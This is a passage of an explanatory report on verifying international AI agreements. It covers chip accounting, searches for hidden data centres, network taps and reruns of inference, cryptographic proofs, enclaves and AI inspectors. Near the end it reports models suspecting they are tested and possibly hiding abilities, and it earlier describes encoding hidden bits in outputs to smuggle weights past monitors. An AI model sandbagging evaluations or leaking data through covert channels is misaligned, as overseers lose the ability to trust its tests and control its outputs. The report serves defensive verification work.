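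Even with good definitions, inspectors cannot directly observe that a training run did not happen, but they can try to account for every large group of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this job into checking four claims: that the state really did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared sites did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared sites. The first three depend on checks inside data centres, while the fourth depends on knowing where the chips are. A cheater will target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so strong checks on three of them are worth little if checks on the remaining one are weak. It might also split a forbidden run, doing half at a hidden site and half in spare hours at a declared one, so inspectors could look for violations half the size of the one they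 want to rule out.

The fourth claim comes down to arithmetic. The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation), times how long they run. Scher and colleagues use the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, as their unit. It can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and they assume 50% utilisation, which leaves about 10^15. At that rate, reaching three different thresholds would take:

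| H100 chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

With more precise numbers, which these chips handle at half the speed, every time in the table doubles.

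The same arithmetic shows how accurate a chip count must be. To be sure that nobody completes a secret run of 10^26 operations within a year, inspectors must account for all but about 3,200 chips. For a run of 10^24 operations, they must account for all but 32, so lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 requires a count 100 times as accurate. In a country with a million chips, a counting error of 1% would leave 10,000 unaccounted for, which is too many for either threshold.

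### What inspectors must see under each kind of rule

A rule requiring advance notice of large training runs needs fairly little verification. If only runs above 10^26 operations require notice, the other parties can tolerate a few thousand unaccounted-for chips and may not need to see any code. They also need a rule for runs that start small and grow past the threshold, because a developer may not know at the start how long it will keep training.

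Under a cap, inspectors need a running total for each training run. They also have to link runs, since a developer could stop just below the cap and later resume training the same model as a new project.

Under a halt, governments will probably want to keep existing AI services running, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. If they cannot do so with enough confidence, the draft treaty requires the chips to be turned off.

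Counting chips helps least when the rule is a list of approved models. Someone who already has a model may need only a few chips to use it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that a small model will run on a personal laptop. Inspectors would have to know about every copy. The paper suggests keeping a model's file inside a few very secure data centres, so that inspectors would have only a few places to watch. This has to start before anyone steals or publishes the model.

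### A strict draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft combines a low cap with a near-complete count of chips. Training runs below 10^22 operations need no permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a state must submit the code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10^24 are banned, though a technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

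The draft treaty allows models that predate it at most 10^23 operations of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many can't be recalled because they are free to download. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling below that because they think superintelligence could well cause human extinction and nobody knows how much training would produce it.

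Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared site and under monitoring. Chips belong to the same group if they share a building, have a fast connection or work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A group just under the limit would need about two years to reach the banned amount.

The most obvious objection is that this gives governments a great deal of power. They would know where nearly all the powerful chips are. The draft also bans some AI research, because better methods would allow ever smaller training runs to produce the same model. Enforcing that ban means keeping track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between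 one and ten people in charge of it. That reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is fairly close.

Another objection is that the chips would still exist. A country with 100,000 of them could leave the treaty and pass 10^24 operations the same afternoon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips because people would lose too much without them, and relies on other countries to respond quickly.

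The approval rule could also be unworkable. A thousand chips can perform 10^22 operations in under three hours, so inspectors from two rival governments would both have to approve a lot of ordinary research in writing.

But the draft's most serious weakness may be its focus on training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much through inference alone. Eleven months later, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that their companies could be close to automating that research. If they are right, a country could obey every limit on training and still make dangerous progress by running the models it already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling inference would require more invasive measures.

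### Counting chips, step by step

Inspectors can start counting chips at the factory. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. They would record how many chips each plant makes and follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers.

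Sales records then show where the chips went. The draft treaty would have governments collect several years of records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, and foreign inspectors would examine a sample. Owners would also declare the chips they have. Each state would keep a register of the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips, and how the chips are connected, and would update it every 90 days.

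Inspectors can now compare the totals. Suppose sales records show that a country has received a million chips. Its register lists 940,000, inspectors have watched the destruction of 30,000, and another 20,000 are in groups too small to declare. That leaves 10,000 unaccounted for. The gap may come from sloppy bookkeeping, but that many chips could also pass 10^24 operations in 28 hours, so someone has to investigate.

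Inspectors also visit the declared sites to count chips and check serial numbers. As with records, they can check a random sample. If 5,000 of a million registered chips are missing, 600 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 32 are missing, it takes about 94,000 checks to have the same chance. Inspectors can also compare a building with its plans to check that it has no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

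Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has removed, added or swapped chips. The inspecting party can also watch the gates, as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Monitoring on this scale has precedent, since the IAEA already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Under the draft, a state must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. It must also keep a broken chip in its inventory until inspectors have certified its destruction, because it could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

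This kind of inspection reveals much less than inspecting the code would. Baker and colleagues consider a list of chips and their locations less sensitive than a record of what the chips compute, because a rival can't use the list to copy a model. But a rival could use it to choose targets for an attack. Military data centres will be especially contentious, and Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities.

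Chips could eventually report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the method fails if the owner can extract the key and give it to another machine. Scher and Thiergart expect secure location checks to take two to four years to develop.

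### Chips that nobody has counted

Every step so far works best for new chips. Millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart, writing that year, knew of no central record of them. Random checks don't help with these chips, because the checks only detect whether registered chips are missing, and these were never registered.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but in November 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. The tenfold range shows how little outsiders know. Even 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in 12 days if someone could gather them and run them together. That lower figure is about thirty times the number of chips inspectors could miss without allowing someone to reach the same total in a year.

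Many of these chips are presumably doing ordinary commercial work, and their owners may be hiding them only because they fear punishment. The draft would let governments buy the chips, or let owners keep them at a monitored site and use them remotely, perhaps with cheap electricity as an incentive. It would also provide payment for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. An amnesty would probably help, though the US government might dislike rewarding people who had broken its export rules. None of these offers would bring out chips that a government had obtained for a secret programme.

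### Searching for undeclared sites

The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment add to that, so a site with 100,000 chips needs roughly 120 megawatts and a grid connection large enough to supply it. Satellites can photograph the transmission lines, substations and cooling equipment, and infrared images show the waste heat. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that none has been turned into a data centre.

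Smaller sites are much harder to spot. One with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data centres held no AI chips. A satellite image is unlikely to show which kind of chip is inside. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so each year the same amount of hidden compute gives off less heat.

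Automated image analysis would let inspectors search much more ground. Software could compare new images of every industrial building in a country with old ones, then flag new substations, unusual heat or construction that doesn't match the register. Suppose it screens 100,000 buildings, 20 of which are hidden AI sites. If it finds 60% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, inspectors get a list of about 1,000 buildings, including 12 real sites. If electricity records then rule out 95% of the wrongly flagged buildings and keep 10 of the real sites, about 60 buildings remain, which is few enough to investigate, and one in six is a real site. But the software can't see inside buildings, and a hidden site within a known data centre may never look unusual.

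Other evidence comes from people and paperwork. Buying transformers and cooling equipment for a data centre, and hiring builders, creates invoices. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and the company's staff could talk. AI projects also tend to involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini.

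If each of 300 people had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If there were only 30 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.2% chance of reporting it, that would fall to 6%. A government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering. Whistleblower programmes are cheap and need no new technology, but they can't be relied on to provide a 95% chance of detection.

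Inspectors who suspect a site that the other side has not declared need a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. If the two sides agree on only a few visits a year, as nearly happened for nuclear tests, good intelligence and image analysis become more valuable because they help inspectors choose which sites to visit. The agreement must also settle who can authorise a visit. In the draft treaty, visits need approval from a council that starts with only the United States and China as members and normally acts by consensus. If consensus applied to these approvals too, either government could block a visit to its own territory.

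### How large a hidden project could be

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips each, if it had the chips. It could then connect 20 of these sites for a training run that needs 100,000 chips. Developers usually prefer to train in one place because chips must constantly exchange results, but Google had already trained a version of Gemini across several data centres. Even if splitting a run made it 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it. Scher and Thiergart say that searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they prefer to track the chips themselves.

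Scher and colleagues were more confident a year later. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Baker and colleagues aim to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is forty times the draft treaty's limit. A system that met this goal could therefore still miss serious breaches of the treaty. Baker and colleagues also trust satellites and searches for hidden sites less than Scher and colleagues do, and treat both as supplements to whistleblowers, intelligence and tracking chips from the factory.

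*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has the most pessimistic starting point. They assume developers will be able to spread training across many data centres with almost no loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites as well as large ones. They also expect outside observation to reveal little about what another country's computers are doing, and hope instead to rely on equipment that both sides install and check.

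But scattering a project also gives inspectors more sites to find. If each of 20 sites has a 10% chance of discovery in a year, and the chances are independent, inspectors will find at least one with 88% probability. At 2% each, the probability is 33%. A state that splits up its chips gains only if each small site is far harder to find than a single large one. The sites may also share suppliers or staff, so that finding one leads to the others.

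All of these size limits are informed guesses. Aaron Scher contributed to three of the four works and Miles Brundage to two, so the works' agreement that chips are the best thing to track is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be. A government could test the guesses within its own borders by having one agency hide a few thousand chips and another look for them.

### How long it would take

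The draft treaty has the fastest timetable. Monitoring begins on the first day for sites above 10,000 chips, by day 10 for sites above 1,000, and by day 100 for sites above 100. The timetable assumes governments have already spent some time locating their large sites. The smallest groups, between 16 and 100 chips, take up to two years. Yet the treaty text gives each state only 120 days to register every group above the limit, so a state acting in good faith could be in breach for more than a year and a half.

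Scher and Thiergart think that a register and physical counts could be ready in less than a year, and joint monitoring of data centre gates within two years, if governments really wanted them. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work to need little preparation. But they think states could get around the more technical checks until engineers have done much more research. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible.

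These estimates differ more than the views behind them. Counting chips takes inspectors, access and patience, while proving what the chips are doing takes equipment that does not exist yet. Governments could start with what they can already check, for instance by requiring notice of only the largest runs and registration of only the largest sites. The 1963 test ban took the same approach by leaving out underground tests. But as Scher and colleagues observe, a gradual start gives a state more time to hide its chips.

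## Checking what declared chips are used for

Once inspectors know where a state's chips are, they still have to find out what the chips compute. No government would let a rival check this directly by reading its code and data, so engineers have looked for ways to check the work without disclosing it. Cankaya's 2026 working draft contains one of the most detailed plans, though nobody has yet built the whole system.

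### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot running at a declared site to summarise a contract. The request and the summary travel along the same optical cable, where a network tap copies everything that passes. The tap can't distinguish the contract from any other data. It cuts the stream into blocks and computes a hash record for each one, a short code that can be used to check whether the data have been changed, without revealing them. If someone later changed one letter of the summary, the code would no longer match.

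Only the hash records go to the inspecting party. A splitter in the outgoing optical fibre sends an identical copy to the inspected party, which computes the same hashes from its own data to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. Each side records the arrival times itself, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry secret information. The inspected party stores the original data and a list of which hash records belong to which piece of work.

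Weeks later, the inspecting party picks some hash records at random, and one of them covers the contract summary. The inspected party could not have prepared for this choice and can no longer alter the record. It must bring the original data, and the details needed to repeat the work, to a sealed facility inside its own data centre. The facility holds at least three small groups of computers, including one that the inspected party trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts and one that a third party supplies. Each group checks the data against the hash record, reruns the declared model on the customer's request and compares the result with the summary that left the site. Software, possibly including an AI inspector, then judges whether the rules allowed this work. If the groups agree, a short message leaves the facility. If nothing is wrong, the message need only contain the selected hash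 records. Nobody on the inspecting side sees the contract, the summary or the model.

If the original data are missing or don't match their hash record, the inspected party fails the check. A rerun with a different result is harder to interpret, because the inspected party may have given false details or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the groups of computers disagree with each other, the system releases no verdict and people have to investigate. Someone could rig a group to disagree and use the disagreements as a yes-or-no signal, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

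*AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (Harack et al., 2026) proposes doing the rerunning off-site, in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A shared centre means fewer places to guard, but the inspected party has to send its secrets there. Cankaya's version keeps the secrets on site but needs a sealed facility for every site.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

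Verification would be simpler if both governments trusted one chip to do the checking, but Cankaya considers that close to impossible. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any parts, and such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

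In Cankaya's design, each government trusts only its own computers. The parts that both governments must trust contain no logic. A basic splitter, for instance, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The fast chips that rerun the AI work don't need to be trustworthy. A small, simple computer sends them the customer's request but not the recorded answer, then compares their output with that answer itself. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match without access to the recorded answer.

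The design relies on physical security instead of trust in the chips. Someone has to watch who enters the data centre, inspect the cabling and make sure that no radio signal or power line carries data around the tap. The sealed facility needs the strictest protection, because one government's computers handle the other's models there. Cankaya thinks a leak of a few bits from it could matter. The facility may be no larger than three server racks, which would make it easier to protect.

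Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 100,000 chips cost about $3.1 billion, so the equipment for a site that size would have to cost less than $310 million, and ideally less than $31 million. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept these costs, but nobody knows yet whether engineers can meet the targets.

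### What could still get past a tap

A party could hide messages in traffic that looks ordinary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that combines a tap with a filter. The filter replaces arbitrary numbers in the traffic, such as those that identify a connection, with random ones. To generate these, each side supplies a number in secret, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result. The filter also sends data out on a fixed schedule, so no one can hide a message in the pauses.

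AI outputs are a bigger problem. If inspectors accept small differences between the original answer and the rerun, a sender can encode a hidden message by choosing among the acceptable words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). In their worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The outputs could then carry 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

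The figure of 0.1 bits comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), whose conclusion is much more reassuring. They found that rerunning could cut the information that outputs can hide to below 0.5%, so that stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Cankaya and colleagues use the same percentage but apply it to a far busier site. An agreement would therefore need to limit the total that can leak from a site, since a per-token limit allows more leakage as traffic grows.

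The device also does not stop secret work inside the data centre, but only makes the results hard to get out. This is a good defence against someone who wants to remove a forbidden model, but a useful research finding may fit on one page, which compresses to several thousand bits. Someone could leak that much within days, even through faked failures. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this danger and want separate checks on how busy the chips are.

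They expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Companies already filter traffic at high speeds, so closing this gap looks like an engineering problem. But nobody has tested the complete device against an opponent.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

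Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the sum back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip does billions of additions for each token, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same request on the same model gave 80 different answers, although the model was set to pick its most likely word every time.

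Inspectors can tolerate these differences or eliminate them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tolerates them. Models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) with some randomness, which software generates from a starting number called a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can rerun the model and predict nearly every choice. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. For each mismatch, the method measures how far the recorded token was from the one the rerun would have produced. If the model was run as declared, most mismatches are near ties, in which the two tokens scored almost equally.

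The researchers tested whether this would expose a provider that secretly stored a model's numbers at low precision to save money. After 300 tokens, the method ranked the low-precision version as more suspicious than the correct one more than 999 times in 1,000. A variant that also records some of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. But those values don't prove that the model wrote the text, because someone could feed it text from elsewhere and record the values it produces. Small changes were also harder to catch. For one model, the method was poor at detecting a slight increase in randomness when the comparison runs of the unaltered model came from two types of chip.

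Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of the differences are predictable. Reruns matched exactly when Cankaya held five things constant: the type of chip, the model file, the software, the division of work among chips, and the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together. The only randomness came from routines for certain compressed models, because those routines add numbers in whatever order they become ready. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the inspected party has to log just one extra number per step.

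With these details, an ordinary processor can imitate an AI chip's rounding. Cankaya wrote software that does this and found no mismatch in one main part of a small model on four types of Nvidia chip. In the other main part, attention, the software reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. Cankaya also got identical results when rerunning larger models of the kind most developers now use on real chips, but the software does not cover these models yet.

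Exact reruns would close most of the hidden channel in AI outputs. They can also expose undeclared work, because extra requests in a batch usually change the rounding of the declared ones. But they can't expose it this way when batch size doesn't affect rounding. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed prompts once they were longer than about 4,000 tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also published routines that give the same result at any batch size, which makes reruns easier but hidden work harder to detect. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines whose rounding reveals the batch size.

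Rerunning a sample takes little compute. Cankaya's example uses 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, enough to expose a party that misreports 0.1% of its records. Rerunning them on a large model takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or roughly an hour on one H100. Imitating the chips in software would keep at least 30 ordinary processors busy all day, which is still trivial for a large data centre.

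### Why training is harder to check

In inference, each answer doesn't depend on the others, so inspectors can rerun one without rerunning the rest. Each step of a training run starts from the model that the previous step produced, so inspectors who want to rerun a step need a copy of the model saved just before it. For a frontier model, that copy can take up several terabytes.

*SciCheck* (2026) handles the storage problem by sampling. It divides a training run into segments, and the developer publishes a hash record covering the saved copies. Segments are then chosen at random for the inspecting party to rerun, and the developer can delete the saved copies for the others. The inspecting party reruns each chosen segment from its saved copy and checks whether the result is close enough to the recorded one.

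The difficulty is again deciding what counts as "close enough". *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the adjustments that each version of the training makes to the model, and sets the permitted difference by running honest training on several kinds of chip. The method caught every attack tried, including one designed to stay just inside the limit, and added 14.3% to the computing required. With the training settings held fixed, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of checks of honest training, which still allows up to 15 false alarms in 3,000 checks. The experiments also covered a fairly easy case, in which a customer pays a company to adapt an open model and a committee may see the data. Two rival states would have to run such checks on a secret model, inside a sealed facility.

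Exact reruns might remove the false alarms, but Cankaya tested only inference. Training uses more routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, which can change the result between runs. Cankaya notes that developers of frontier models already tend to prefer predictable replacements because they make training more stable.

Taps are also harder to place for training than for inference. For inference, Cankaya can draw the monitored boundary around a few hundred chips, since mostly text and files cross it. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge sets of numbers, so the inspecting party must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap much faster internal cables and record only random samples of the traffic.

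Sampling is also less likely to catch a single false segment. If a run has 10,000 segments and one is false, checking 100 of them finds it 1% of the time. This hardly matters for a cap on compute, because one segment barely changes the total, but it matters a great deal for a rule about what the model learned, since a short stretch of training on forbidden data might be enough to break the rule. A developer could also present pieces of different runs as one run. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that take little compute on every segment, along with rules such as requiring the training data to be in a verifiably random order. They would also require any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history, so that inspectors can work backwards from inference to training.

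### Enclaves, proofs and physical measurements

Recomputation has several rivals, which differ most in whom the inspecting party has to trust.

| Method | What it can show | Overhead | Maturity | Whom the inspecting party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Sampled work matches its declaration | Very little computing, plus taps and guards | Parts tested, full system unbuilt | Its own computers and the physical guards |
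| Secure enclave | Which software and model a chip loaded | Low | On sale, but difficult for the largest models | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A fixed model produced a given output | About 40 to 95 times the inference, in recent systems | Working prototypes | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Power measurement | Roughly what kind of work the chips do | No extra AI computing | Early research | Its own sensors |
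| Memory challenge | What a machine's memory holds | Minutes to hours of lost work for a full wipe | Early research | Its own timing device |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key from the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Current versions are also typically unsuitable for large-scale work with the biggest models.

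Harack thinks enclaves are good enough for most commercial models and would start with them. But he thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on them if a state like the United States or China tried hard to break in. Another problem for an agreement between those two is that many of the chips come from Nvidia, an American company. China would have to trust Nvidia to keep American spies out, and the United States would have to worry about Chinese engineers with unlimited physical access to the chips.

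Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem by showing mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The party making the proof (the prover) first commits to the model, much as with a hash record. Most of the work in an AI model consists of very long sums, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how to check one. The verifier sends a random number, the prover must answer with a formula that fits it, and each round halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, and a false total would almost certainly lead to a contradiction.

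These proofs have become much faster to produce. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model more than twice as large. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as the inference took. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model.

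FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, does hide the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long as plain inference. It works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but Solberg points out that it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only one output token per proof.

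Both systems also replace the model that data centres normally run with a version that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. In one test, Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. It scored within two percentage points of the original on two standard tests, so users might hardly notice the change. But the proofs cover only this version, so a state would have to serve it to everyone.

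Inspectors need only a sample, so zero-knowledge proofs may be workable even with an overhead of 50 or 1,000 times. Cankaya calculates that, at the speed of the older zkLLM, 100 chips out of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Cankaya therefore keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option that would remove the need for the sealed facility. The inspecting party would still need taps or something similar to know that the proofs covered all the work.

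Proofs of training are further behind. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is faster, taking 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but it proves only that a finished model performs as claimed on text the auditor chose. Inspectors can learn little from this about how much compute was used to train the model.

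Physical measurements could help monitor work that taps can't detect. Power sensors give a coarse picture, perhaps enough to tell training from inference. The workshop summary treats this coarseness as an advantage because it reveals few commercial secrets to a rival. The inspecting party can also use its own sensors, so it doesn't have to trust signals from the other side's chips.

Memory challenges are more precise. The inspecting party requests a randomly chosen piece of the data a machine should be holding and times the reply. Reading from local memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another machine adds one or two. The inspecting party can also fill the whole memory with random numbers and then request some of them back, to show that no room is left for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for a few hundred chips, and hours if the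 check includes their disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a data centre network.

### Pilots

Amodo is one of two companies testing some of this on real hardware. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has also run early memory-wiping experiments, and according to Cankaya it is studying whether passive splitters work at the speeds of a data centre's internal cables. The answer will determine how quickly anyone could tap the cables that carry training traffic.

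Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is better than letting the builders evaluate their own equipment. Amodo's description of the two projects gives no detection rates for either, so the numbers above still come from separate experiments on single components. Both pilots are also far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

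### Testing what a model can do

Some agreements would permit only models that had passed a safety test, so inspectors would have to examine the model. Its owner won't hand it over, and the testers may not want to reveal their questions, because a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge and a developer who has seen the questions can train the model to pass.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which it put a Gemini Flash Lite model and outside testers' questions into a secure enclave, so that the testers could not see the model and Google could not see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that had earlier taken part in a related demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In that demonstration,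 the participants inspected the code together before running it on each other's private data.

The enclave in DeepMind's pilot was a Google Cloud product, so it came from the company being tested. That may be acceptable for a commercial test, but a rival state would want its own computers involved, as in Cankaya's facility.

Inspectors also have to know that the model in use is the one that passed. They can record a hash of the model file during the test. Later, they can rerun a random sample of real requests on a file with the same hash and check that it gives the recorded answers. According to the workshop summary, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, so companies may develop the tools without a treaty. However, any further training changes the file and would require a new test. The instructions and tools around a model can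 also change what it can do without changing the file. Cankaya's draft would have states report those too.

None of this helps if a model behaves differently when tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen. It might then behave more cautiously than usual or hide an ability, and a government that wanted its model approved could train it to do so.

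Records of real use partly avoid the problem. The taps capture what a model did for actual customers, when there were fewer signs of a test, and the sealed facility can examine a sample of the records without showing them to anyone. These records show how the model behaves in ordinary work, but they provide little evidence about dangerous abilities that nobody has yet asked it to use.

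## Using AI systems as inspectors

Rerunning a customer's request can show that the declared model gave the recorded answer, but not whether the answer helped someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Judging that requires reading the record, and several designers want to give this job to an AI inspector, an AI system that reads evidence and judges compliance. ("AI monitoring" here means monitoring by AI systems.) Language models have done parts of the job fairly well in early experiments, but it is much less clear that two rival governments could agree on which model to trust.

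### Why not use people or simpler software?

Some rules can be checked without judgement. Cankaya observes that checking whether a model is on an approved list is mechanical, because its hash record either matches or doesn't. But deciding whether a conversation amounts to fraud, a covert influence campaign or help with a biological weapon requires interpretation. A keyword search for "anthrax", for example, would flag a veterinary textbook and miss a request that avoided the word.

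People could make these judgements, but reading a million records a day at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 4,000 inspectors working eight-hour days. A dozen or so people could read a sample of 3,000 records a day, but they would be reading a rival's secrets, and nobody can make them forget what they read. The parties could erase an AI inspector's memory after each job and let only its verdict leave the sealed facility.

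In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated facts about a model without leaking secrets, but that this would require favourable advances in AI. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses fitting AI chips with secure processors to check what the chips do, and suggests that a language model running locally could carry out the check.

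### Telling training from inference

Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude. It reads measurements from AI chips, including their power use, temperature, memory use and how busy they are. It judges whether the chips were doing training or inference and how large the model was, and lists the signals behind its conclusions. For example, chips in training tend to work in step, so their power use may follow a regular rhythm, whereas power use during inference rises and falls with customer demand. A person could check the same measurements for this rhythm.

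Cankaya gives no accuracy figures for this demonstration. An ordinary classifier, a much simpler program trained for one task, might do as well. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise its work, though it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of job looks like. A language model is more likely to be worth using where the evidence consists of text or code.

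### Private files and one-word answers

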